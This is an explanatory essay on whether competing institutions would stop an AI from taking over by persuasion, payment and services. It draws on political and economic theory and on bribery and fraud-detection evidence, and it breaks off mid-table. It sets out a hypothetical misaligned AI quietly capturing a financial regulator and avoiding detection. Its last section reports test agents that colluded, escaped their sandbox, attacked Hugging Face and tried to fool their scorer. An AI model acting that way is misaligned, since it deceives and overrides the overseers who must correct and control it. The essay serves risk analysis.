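# Rival institutions as an obstacle to AI takeover without force

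## Why might rival institutions stop an AI that uses no force?

In discussions of AI risk, a takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the wishes of the people who build and use them. Many accounts of how this could happen involve weapons, engineered diseases or armies of robots. In others, the AI uses no force, but persuades, pays, advises and makes itself useful until officeholders no longer decide much of importance. Whether that could succeed depends partly on how capable the AI is and partly on the society around it, in which governments, courts, companies, newspapers and parties compete and watch one another. Some writers think this competition protects people, since an AI that had won over one institution would still have to deal with the others, while other writers think it would help the AI.

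### The terms and a hypothetical case

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use nearly the same definition in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In one of their examples, someone sends a robot to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible," and the robot might steal them even though nobody intends any harm.

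An AI takes over without force when it gains lasting control over human decisions through persuasion, money, services or influence over institutions, without using weapons or physical coercion. An AI that ran the finances of every large party in a country, and could cut off any candidate's funding, would have made substantial progress toward takeover. Swinging a single election would not count if voters could undo the result at the next one, because the control would not last.

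An institution here is any organised body with power of its own, such as a ministry, a firm, a court or a newspaper. Capture happens when an institution keeps its form and legal powers but its decisions come to serve an outside party. For example, a captured newspaper might publish under the same name while its main creditor chooses the stories. Institutional pluralism means that power lies with many institutions that do not answer to one another. A country has it if the government cannot dismiss judges, does not own the press and shares the power to tax with its provinces. Twenty agencies under one minister do not count, because they all answer to the same person. Countervailing power is the ability of one powerful body to limit another. For example, a union that can shut down a factory limits how far the owner can cut wages.

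Suppose a national financial regulator buys an AI system to read banks' filings. At first the system only flags errors. Within a few years it ranks the banks for inspection, drafts the reports and recommends the fines, and the staff have come to trust it and sign nearly everything it produces. The system is misaligned, and one of the goals it has picked up is to spread its own use. It begins to give lenient ratings to banks that lend to companies running copies of it, and to send inspectors to banks that refuse. The AI has now captured the regulator, even though no law has changed and the head of the regulator still testifies to parliament and believes she is in charge. But the central bank, the finance ministry, courts, journalists, foreign supervisors and aggrieved bankers don't answer to the regulator, and the protective argument is that they would stop the AI from getting much further.

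### Madison and Galbraith

The idea that rivals are good at keeping each other in check is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), which defended the proposed Constitution of the United States. Madison wanted to stop one branch of government from gradually absorbing the others, and he thought that written boundaries between them would not be enough.

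Madison's solution starts with making the branches independent. The members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no branch should control another's salaries, because judges whose pay depends on the legislature are independent in name only. The people in each branch then need the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He expected officials to defend the powers of their office because those powers are their own, so the system need not count on their virtue. He also expected state and federal governments to check each other, and a large republic to contain so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite for an unjust purpose.

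Two features of this mechanism matter when the threat is an AI. First, it works only while officials gain most by guarding their office. An outside party that can offer the head of a regulator a better career or an easier job weakens that incentive, even though the branches remain separate on paper. Second, Madison worried about one branch encroaching on another, in which case the injured branch knows it has lost something. When an AI captures the regulator in the hypothetical case, no other institution loses any of its powers.

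Galbraith found a comparable restraint in markets, which he described in a chapter on countervailing power in *American Capitalism* (1952; reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, 2001). Economists had long taught that competition restrains a powerful seller because rival sellers undercut it. By the middle of the twentieth century, a few giant firms dominated many American industries and had largely stopped competing on price, yet their power was still limited. Galbraith argued that the restraint now came from organised workers and large buyers. For example, when a manufacturer plans its production around a retail chain's orders, the chain can often win a discount just by leaving the manufacturer unsure about the next order.

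Galbraith argued that such counterweights grow by themselves, whereas Madison and the other founders had to design theirs. When one side of a market has power, people on the other side have a reason to organise, and by doing so they can win a share of the strong side's gains. He noted that the strongest American unions faced the strongest corporations, in steel, cars and rubber. Agriculture had no major union, because most farmers had no power over their workers and no monopoly profits to share. In California, where large farmers did have such power, workers kept trying to organise.

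Galbraith's account of countervailing power gives some reasons to doubt that rival institutions would stop a powerful AI. Countervailing power can be slow to develop. Galbraith wrote that steelworkers were at the mercy of the mills at the turn of the century and still worked a twelve-hour day in the early 1920s. The people who build countervailing power also want a share of the strong party's gains, not necessarily an end to its power, so a bank or ministry that profits from an AI's favour may settle for better terms. Galbraith held that countervailing power stops working when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with many waiting customers need not yield to any one of them. Institutions competing for scarce AI services would have the same weak bargaining position as those customers. He also remarked that a market with few sellers helps a strong buyer play one off against another, so the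 same mechanism can strengthen a party that is already powerful.

Economists never fully accepted the theory. Christopher Snyder reports in his survey *Countervailing Power* (2008) that it is hard to model, and that in some models strong buyers raise prices for the public. Studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services, one of which he co-wrote, found that large buyers got discounts only where several suppliers competed. Large buyers facing a monopolist got none, and a regulator with only one possible supplier of AI would be in much the same position.

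### The four conditions

The protective argument is often put as a general confidence that somebody would step in. It becomes easier to test as four conditions, shown here with the hypothetical regulator:

1. Some institutions remain uncaptured. The central bank and the courts, say, still reach decisions that the AI does not steer.
2. They notice. Someone sees the pattern in the lenient ratings, and can tell a captured regulator from one that is merely lax or overworked.
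3. They act together. Enough of them agree on what has happened, and move at the same time, to outweigh the regulator and the banks that benefit from it.
4. They can reverse what was done. Switching off the system may be the easy part, if by then the favoured banks have grown too large to fail and the staff who could inspect a bank unaided have left.

All four conditions must hold. An independent central bank offers no protection if it doesn't notice what the AI is doing, or if it notices but cannot find an ally. The third condition matters even where a single court can annul the regulator's decisions, because the court still needs other people to carry out its rulings. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. For all four to hold 90 percent of the time, each would need a chance of about 97 percent.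 These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real ones.

The conditions can also conflict. Institutions that share no staff, suppliers or information are harder to capture together, but they also find it harder to compare what they have seen. Madison trusted that a broad coalition could still form around justice and the general good, though one may not form quickly around a harm that is technical and disputed.

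People who say that pluralism protects against AI may mean either a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that pluralism slows an AI down, because the AI has more people to win over, more chances of being exposed, and more offices to keep under control once it has captured them. The strong claim is that takeover without force fails in any society with enough independent institutions. The weak claim is easy to believe, and it does not require all four conditions to hold, since a watchful central bank that fails to rescue the regulator may still delay the AI by several years. The delay helps only if people use it to fix the AI or build better defences.

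Evidence that rival institutions would delay an AI is easily mistaken for evidence that they would stop it. If they had a 95 percent chance of defeating each attempt at capture, they would have only about a 36 percent chance of defeating twenty independent attempts. Real attempts would not be independent. The defenders' best hope is that one exposed attempt would put every institution on guard against the next, but an AI that learns from its failures would also gain from repeated attempts.

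### Who expects protection, and why

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that an AI could pull far enough ahead of its competitors to take over. They distinguish short-term AI, which does work that people can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term AI, which plans over years and among many other agents. They argue that a long-term AI would always face humans equipped with short-term AI. In their thought experiment, a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competes against a firm run entirely by AI.

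Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little edge, because the future of a large society is chaotic. Better analysis improves forecasts up to some horizon, but beyond it simple rules of thumb do just as well. They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2. If raw information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, top executives would come from the top tenth of a percent. They also doubt that engineers could easily train long-term planners by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If each step of a plan has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward *H* steps away is (1 − *p*)^*H*. With *p* at 1 percent, that is about 37 percent for a hundred steps and roughly 4 in 100,000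 for a thousand.

The argument supports a world of roughly matched competitors, which the first condition needs. It is weaker on capture. Differences among Swedish men are little evidence about a system far outside the human range, or one that can run thousands of negotiations at once. Part of the argument is also out of date, since Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had done little outside games, and developers now use it routinely to train their leading systems. Most importantly, the regulator in the hypothetical case is a human institution with an AI assistant. Barak and Edelman reply that short-term systems cannot, by design, hold long-term goals, though they concede in a footnote that training might produce such goals by accident. They admit to being sceptical about social manipulation, remarking that superior intelligence is little help in taking a bone from a dog.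 But an AI with money would more likely offer people something in exchange.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the institutions themselves. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species and expect people to keep control of it as they have of earlier technologies. Existing controls on consequential decisions, from financial controls to safety regulation, "create multiple layers of protection" against catastrophic misalignment. They also expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones, and they expect adoption to take decades. By one estimate they cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

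The proving period would catch the paperclip thief but might not catch the regulator's system, which did good work for years before it began to steer. Narayanan and Kapoor regard an AI that behaves well until it has power as an engineering problem, and they expect AI to help detect the deception. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, other institutions will have less time to notice a capture before they depend on similar systems.

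They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Even if that proves right, it covers only part of the danger, because an AI could also offer people money and services that serve their interests, as lenient ratings do for bankers.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two leading advocates of protection through institutions, are cautious about rivalry itself. They favour polycentric regulation, meaning several regulators, ideally in competition, instead of one. They say this would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, because defence against a superintelligence would require humanity to unite and concentrate power. They think that scenario is unlikely, so they still recommend competition among regulators, but cautiously and with readiness to change course. They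 therefore accept that the independence behind the first condition could undermine the third.

The most confident version of this argument comes from Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI online. He debated Liron Shapira, host of the programme *Doom Debates*, in 2026. In Shapira's summary, Narayanan holds that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data center, and that a market in which many parties must pay will keep any single AI from taking control of the future. Narayanan calls scenarios that skip this step perpetual motion machines. He holds this view even though he expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within a year. Shapira reports Narayanan's probability of doom by 2050 as "literally zero", but when first asked on air, Narayanan said 0 percent, with perhaps 5 percent at the high end.

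The point about payment is a good objection to stories in which an AI multiplies without anyone's help. It is a weaker objection to takeover without force, where people pay because they get something in return. In the hypothetical case, the favoured banks profit from financing the data centers. The people who pay are a check only if they notice what they are paying for and would rather stop, so the second and third conditions still apply.

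Others value pluralism but doubt that its existing form is enough. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They base this label on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and approving loans, not on a claim that they are persons. They divide power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. A takeover without force could draw on all but the last. They propose checks and balances similar to Madison's, redesigned for four actors. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies because it presupposes a state that can distribute power.

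Opponents of the strong claim reply that an AI would never have to face these institutions as a group, since it can approach each one separately and offer it an advantage over its rivals. This strategy is called divide and conquer, which means defeating a group that could win if it united, by treating its members differently or separately. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have each argued that an AI could use rivalry in some similar way.

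## How much harder is it to capture many institutions than one?

The simplest way for an AI to win over several institutions is to offer each one enough to give in. Two economists have worked out what it costs a government to do this with news outlets.

### A model of buying the press

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, modelled a politician who pays the press to hide bad news. The model has a politician who wants to stay in office, *n* identical news outlets, and voters. The politician is either good or bad at governing, but voters can't tell which before the election, because the results of a war or a large building project arrive later.

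The game has three steps:

1. If she is bad, there is some chance that the outlets obtain proof of it. She learns what they have and privately offers each one a payment for silence.
2. Each outlet either takes the money and reports nothing, or refuses and publishes.
3. The voters see whatever the outlets published, and either keep her or replace her with an unknown challenger.

Outlets can hide proof but cannot invent it. Readers divide equally among the outlets that carry the story, and one outlet carrying it is enough to inform every voter.

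Suppose eight outlets have the story, and it is worth 10 in sales and advertising. Silencing seven of them gains the politician nothing, since the eighth would still tell everyone, so she pays only if she expects all eight to accept. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore infer that the other seven are about to go quiet, and that if it refused, it would have the story to itself and earn 10. She must pay each outlet 10, or 80 in total, even though each would earn only 1.25 if all eight published.

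Suppose there are *n* outlets. Let *a* be what the story is worth to an outlet that is the only one to publish it, and let *r* be what staying in office is worth to the politician. Let τ (tau) be what it costs her to give an outlet one unit of benefit. She buys off all the outlets if *n* ≤ *r*/(τ*a*), and none otherwise. If *r* is 60, *a* is 10 and τ is 1, she buys off the press when there are six outlets but not when there are eight.

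Laws against bribery raise τ because hiding a payment is expensive, but policy favours can lower it. The carmaker FIAT controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003, and Besley and Prat point out that it could gain from limits on Asian car imports or from new roads. If a policy costs the politician 5 and brings the owner 10, τ is one half and she can capture twelve outlets.

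The price also falls when outlets that look separate share an owner. If one company owns all eight, it would earn 10 in total by publishing in all of them, so 10 is enough to buy their silence. If two companies owned four outlets each, it would cost 20.

The total cost of the bribes falls sharply again when few outlets know the story. In an extension of the model, each outlet decides how much to spend on reporting, and the politician has to bribe only those that found the story. If two of the eight found it, she pays 20. If she can afford to bribe six, voters learn the truth only when at least seven outlets have the story, so their protection depends on the seventh-best newsroom. That newsroom has less reason to investigate than the six better ones, because they can expect either a bribe or the whole audience, while it expects to share the story with the other outlets.

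The number of outlets in a market is also weak evidence, by itself, of how free they are. Suppose a story would bring in total revenue of 10, proof of it turns up half the time, and an outlet costs 1 to set up. The expected revenue is 5, which supports five free outlets. A politician who can afford to bribe six would buy all five, and the prospect of bribes would draw in a sixth. If setting up cost half as much, ten free outlets could survive, too many for her to buy.

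Besley and Prat compared their conclusions with data from 88 countries. Where the state held at least 30 percent of the market among the top five newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five papers had more than three quarters of the newspaper market, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and claim no causal link. Causation could run the other way, since a leader who stays in office long enough may well buy up the press.

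The high price in the model depends on a newspaper's reward for breaking a story that its rivals have dropped. Central banks and courts don't make money by selling news. An official who exposes a captured regulator may gain some credit, but may also start a long quarrel with a neighbouring agency. If speaking up alone were worth 1 to each of eight institutions instead of 10, capturing all eight would cost 8 instead of 80. However, some institutions care enough about their reputation to refuse any sum, and the model doesn't include outlets like that.

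### The bribes of Vladimiro Montesinos

Data on what it costs to bribe institutions are rare, because people who pay bribes seldom keep records. Vladimiro Montesinos, who headed Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, was an exception. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners while the constitution stayed in place, and he made them sign contracts and filmed himself counting out the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to secure Fujimori a third term. Montesinos also ran death squads, so Peru is not a pure case of capture without force, but he preferred to pay prominent people.

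| Whom he paid | How many he bought | Usual monthly price for each | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition members of Congress | 17 of 69 | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | Enough for a majority, such as three of five on the Supreme Court | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | Every widely watched one | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | Over $3 million |

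The total for judges is partly a guess, because the records are incomplete. Even so, the largest channel alone received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined.

McMillan and Zoido explain the gap mainly by bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and five others to stay in the opposition and inform for him. Because he had two more switchers than he needed, no single member's choice decided the outcome, so none could demand a huge bribe. A television channel could, because any widely watched channel he had not bought could damage him on its own.

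A simpler explanation is that television owners were richer than judges and harder to impress. McMillan and Zoido accept that this played some part, but note that the channels were deep in debt. It is also hard to check whether Montesinos paid the sum the model predicts, because nobody knows what Peru's largest channel would have earned as the only one to broadcast a scandal.

The model fits Peru badly in one respect. It implies that a captor buys every informed outlet or none, because one free outlet informs everybody, but Montesinos left several alone. The newspapers *La República* and *El Comercio* and the magazine *Caretas* kept reporting abuses despite lawsuits and death threats, and the government survived their reports for years. Montesinos dismissed *El Comercio* as unimportant because it printed only 80,000 copies. He seems to have been right for most of the period, because most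 Peruvians got their news from television.

Montesinos's mistake was failing to control Channel N, a small cable channel owned by *El Comercio* that had only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained a tape, taken from his office by his bookkeeper, that showed Montesinos paying another congressman $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford the subscription. Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down, but they began to broadcast the tape as well. President Fujimori then fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

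A free channel with proof of wrongdoing is not always enough to remove a leader. In the same year, an opposition politician in Ukraine released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in power. To explain why Fujimori fell, McMillan and Zoido suggest that he was already weak, after two years of slow growth and an election many Peruvians thought he had rigged, and that film of a bribe is harder to deny than a newspaper's account of one.

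Montesinos could also afford the television channels. According to his bookkeeper, the intelligence service was taking in $8 million to $9 million a month in 2000, and payments to the channels used a little over a third of that. Peru had several private broadcasters, and Montesinos could probably have bought a few more with that income. The number of outlets needed to protect a country therefore depends on how much the captor can spend.

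### All, most or one

Montesinos needed all of the big television channels but only a quarter of the opposition in Congress. So we can't judge much about how hard capture is from the number of institutions in a country until we know how many of them a captor needs, which depends on what he needs them for.

Keeping a secret requires the silence of everyone who has both the proof and an audience. Having many institutions protects best in this case, because the captor must silence each additional one. He must also keep them all quiet for as long as he wants to stay in power. Montesinos therefore paid in monthly instalments, since a single large payment would have left the recipient free to talk afterwards.

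Winning a vote requires only a majority. Here more members can even help the captor, if he is more likely than not to win each one. Consider nine institutions and suppose, unrealistically, that the attempts to capture them are independent:

| Chance of capturing each institution | All nine needed | Five of nine needed | One particular institution needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.002 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |
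| 50 percent | 0.2 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 70 percent | 4 percent | 90 percent | 70 percent |

A vote of nine protects better than a single decision-maker if the captor has a 30 percent chance of capturing each decision-maker, but worse if the chance is 70 percent.

The last column describes an institution on which the others depend. McMillan and Zoido argue that the media had this role in Peru. An honest judge who knew about the corrupt ones could have spoken out, but Montesinos controlled television, so few people would have heard, and he could have slandered the judge. They write V(*M*, *J*) for the value to the captor of controlling the media (*M* = 1) and the judiciary (*J* = 1). In their account, V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0. Controlling the media alone is worth something, and controlling the courts as well adds to it, but controlling the courts without the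 media is worth nothing, because the public would find out.

The dependence ran in the other direction too, because control of the courts made it possible to take a television channel whose owner would not sell. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Peru's second-largest channel, said that he had turned down $19 million in exchange for a government veto over his news programmes. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, without which he could not legally own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Such dependence is a serious weakness in any calculation that multiplies the separate chances of capturing each institution, since the second may be much easier to capture once the first is under control.

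The regulator's AI system in the hypothetical case may face all of these arrangements at once. To keep its lenient ratings secret, it must deal with everyone who could prove what it is doing. To keep a law that favours it, it needs a majority in parliament. If all the other agencies get their bank figures from the regulator, the system already controls the institution they depend on, and the central bank's independence is worth much less than its statutes suggest.

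### An AI that pays in services

A politician who pays one newspaper has less money left to pay others, but an AI that drafts one ministry's reports can do the same for a hundred other ministries at little extra cost. The ministries may even pay the developer for it. In the model, this means a very low τ. If a service worth 10 to an institution cost the AI 0.1 to provide, τ would be 0.01, and a captor who could afford six outlets at τ = 1 could now afford six hundred. Such a service is also legal, so neither side has to hide it as Montesinos hid his bribes.

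In another version of the model, which is even closer to this case, Besley and Prat consider a government that cannot pay cash but can reward friendly outlets with exclusive interviews at no cost to itself. The government captures the press if each outlet would gain more from an interview, even one that every other outlet also gets, than from breaking the story alone. More outlets still make capture harder, because an interview is worth little when every outlet has one.

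How much harder it is to capture many institutions depends partly on whether the AI's services lose value as they spread. A forecast that lets one bank trade ahead of the others is like an exclusive interview, worth less to each recipient as more receive it. Suppose that such forecasts are worth 40 in total, divided equally among the institutions that receive them, and that speaking out alone is worth 10. Eight recipients would get 5 each and prefer to speak out, while three would get about 13 each and prefer to keep quiet. But a system that halves a ministry's paperwork is just as useful when every other ministry has one. If it is worth 12 to each ministry, the AI can silence any number of them, so adding more gives no protection.

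The AI must also be able to take the service away from an institution that speaks up. A ministry that can switch to an equally good system from another developer loses little by speaking up, so competition among AI developers makes institutions harder to silence. That protection disappears if the alternatives are copies of the same misaligned model. The AI could also make institutions easier to silence with offers that set them against one another. It may not need to bargain, because officials who depend on a system may be reluctant to look for faults in it even if nobody has threatened to remove it.

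### Can an AI persuade instead of pay?

An AI does not need to pay an institution that sincerely agrees with it. The strongest evidence on how well AI systems persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Each participant chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, without being told which it was. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

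The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters moved people 6 points less than the AI systems did, and in the third experiment the canvassers moved them 5.9 points less than the AI systems did. Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI systems to about 4 points.

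The AI systems won through volume and speed, writing 294 words per message and answering in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims.

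The fourth experiment measured donations. After talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 7 pence more on average after talking to a canvasser and about 21 pence more after talking to an AI.

These effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants in the first three experiments again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among those people the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift.

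These numbers don't measure the odds of winning over a ministry. The participants were paid volunteers who had nothing to lose by changing their minds, could give away at most £1, and heard only one side. An official who receives an argument for deregulating a bank will usually also hear from the bank's rivals and from colleagues whose jobs depend on the current rules. Officials also have time to prepare written replies, whereas the human persuaders had to type during the conversation and could not paste in text. The AI's advantage came from how quickly it could produce claims, so it may be smaller where people argue through documents, and smaller still if the other side also has an AI.

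The fading of persuasion matters less for some decisions than for others. If an AI persuades a minister to sign a ten-year contract, the contract lasts even if she later changes her mind. But if the AI needs her to defend the contract against critics for years, it has to keep persuading her.

An AI's success at changing officials' opinions would also be a poor guide to how they would vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no correlation between the AI's effects on what people thought and its effects on what they did.

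Persuasion of this strength looks most useful to a captor in elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments in which people talked to chatbots that argued for a candidate. About one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, cautioned that intentions are not votes. If people did vote as they said they would, an AI that reached enough voters could decide a close election. But an AI with a one-in-ten chance of persuading each member of a nine-person board would win a majority less than once in a thousand tries, if the members decided independently. Real board members influence each other, so an AI that convinced the chair might win several others too.

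Traits other than persuasiveness can also help a model in a group. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that put language models into group discussions with assigned roles, some of them adversarial. More persuasive models did not consistently improve their groups' results, and compliance may have helped adversarial models blend in and avoid early detection. The regulator's system drafts reports and does not debate, so it resembles the compliant models more than the persuasive ones.

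There is little sign so far that AI persuasion has much influence outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, but that there is no evidence it works in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects persuasive ability to be hard to turn into influence. Their doubts carry more weight for fundraising and campaigning, where people would advertise a method that worked, than for an AI that conceals its goals.

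Part of the difficulty is reaching people at all. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation, which few people would give a stranger's chatbot without being paid. This obstacle disappears inside an institution that relies on AI, such as a regulator whose staff consult their system every working day. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations sustain the persuasive effect or add to it.

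## Would rivals notice that one institution had been captured?

The central bank, the courts and the newspapers cannot resist a captured regulator until they learn that it has been captured. The regulator does not report to them, and its head would not alert them because she believes she is in charge. Political scientists have long studied the similar problem of how the United States Congress finds out what government agencies are doing.

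### Inspections and complaints

Legislators cannot follow the daily decisions of every agency. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways of coping, called police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the article list examples such as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. Patrols are expensive, partly because many of the decisions they check are fine. With a fire alarm, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and it steps in when somebody complains.

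Fire alarms take less work for Congress because the people affected monitor the agency themselves. They can also deter misconduct by officials who expect complaints. Hall and Miler (2008) read McCubbins and Schwartz as saying that groups unhappy with an agency will "invariably" sound the alarm. They add that researchers know far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene.

Institutions that don't answer to one another usually have no right to open each other's files, so they learn about misconduct mainly when it hurts them or when somebody brings them a complaint. For example, a bank can sue its regulator, and a newspaper can print a leaked memo. In the hypothetical case, banks that refuse to lend to companies running copies of the AI get extra inspections, so they have a reason to complain.

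But suppose the AI stops punishing anyone and instead gives lenient ratings to 20 banks out of 100, treating the other 80 exactly as an honest regulator would. The 20 are pleased, and the 80 have lost little that they can see. A banking crisis becomes somewhat more likely, but the harm would fall on depositors and taxpayers, who don't read bank ratings. Nobody sounds an alarm, although the AI controls the regulator as fully as before.

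Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, also produces false alarms, because banks complain about regulators in ordinary years too. Suppose that 2 percent of regulators are captured, and that 60 percent of the captured ones and 15 percent of the honest ones face a burst of complaints. An outsider who sees such a burst should put the chance of capture at only about 8 percent. To learn more, the outsider would have to inspect the regulator directly, as in police-patrol oversight.

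Rival institutions have weak reasons to check whether one of them has been captured. Suppose five of them could each inspect a regulator at a cost of 3, and each would gain 2 from the findings. The inspection is worth 10 to the five together, but none of them would pay for it alone. Adding a sixth institution doesn't change this. They would need to share the cost, or a law would have to give one of them the job and the budget.

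### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Few people keep statistics on captured institutions, but corporate fraud is better recorded and similar in that someone inside an organisation is hiding something that several outside bodies could find. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. According to the NBER's summary of an earlier version, they started with alleged frauds at companies with more than $750 million in assets, screened out frivolous lawsuits, and ended up with 230 cases.

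In that earlier version, Dyck and colleagues credit employees with revealing 19 percent of the cases, industry regulators 16 percent, and the media and auditors 14 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the stock market, revealed only 6 percent.

These numbers are the best evidence in this section for the protective argument. No single group found more than a fifth of the frauds, and Dyck and colleagues conclude that detection depends on many different groups. If a company had corrupted all of its auditors, the other groups would still have been looking. Even if an AI had captured the whole SEC, the groups that found the other 94 percent of frauds would have remained, as long as they did not rely on the SEC for information.

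People who could expose corporate fraud often have little incentive to do so. The published article attributes whether people speak up to their access to information and to rewards in money or reputation. According to Business Ethics' *Who detects corporate fraud?* (2010), the article found that auditors and analysts seem to gain little from exposing fraud, and employees seem to lose by it. The two exceptions were journalists, who gained from large cases, and employees who could bring a qui tam suit. In such a suit, over false claims against the government, the person who supplies the evidence can receive part of the money recovered. The earlier version found that these rewards affected detection without producing more frivolous suits.

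The regulator's staff in the hypothetical case are worse placed than these employees. They sign reports the system drafted, so few have compared a rating with the bank's actual books. One who did find a pattern would risk her career by reporting it, and she could hardly claim a share of recovered money if the government had not lost any. Journalists would still be interested, but they would need an inside source.

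The study also covers only the 230 frauds that came to light, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all frauds at these companies stayed hidden. And a company that invents profits is likely to run short of cash eventually, which gives investors and creditors a reason to ask questions. A captured regulator may never give outsiders a similar reason, because the banks it favours can stay profitable for years.

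Governments can increase patrolling. After a series of large frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the duties of auditors and others responsible for catching fraud. According to Dyck and colleagues, the share of cases found by people with an explicit duty to look rose from 35 percent before the act to slightly more than 50 percent afterwards. This fits the view that patrols work better when a law requires them, but the share could also have risen because employees and journalists were finding fewer frauds.

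### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The case shows how long separate organisations took to notice an AI doing what nobody had asked it to do, although the agents did not capture an institution.

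An agent here is a running copy of an AI model that works on a task by itself and can run commands on a computer. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. They worked in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet, with some safeguards switched off to show their full ability. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

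The agents found one another through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, where they left messages. They later used flaws in it to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the attack at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, who exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers.

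| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving messages in Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The agents were still trading messages in June. |
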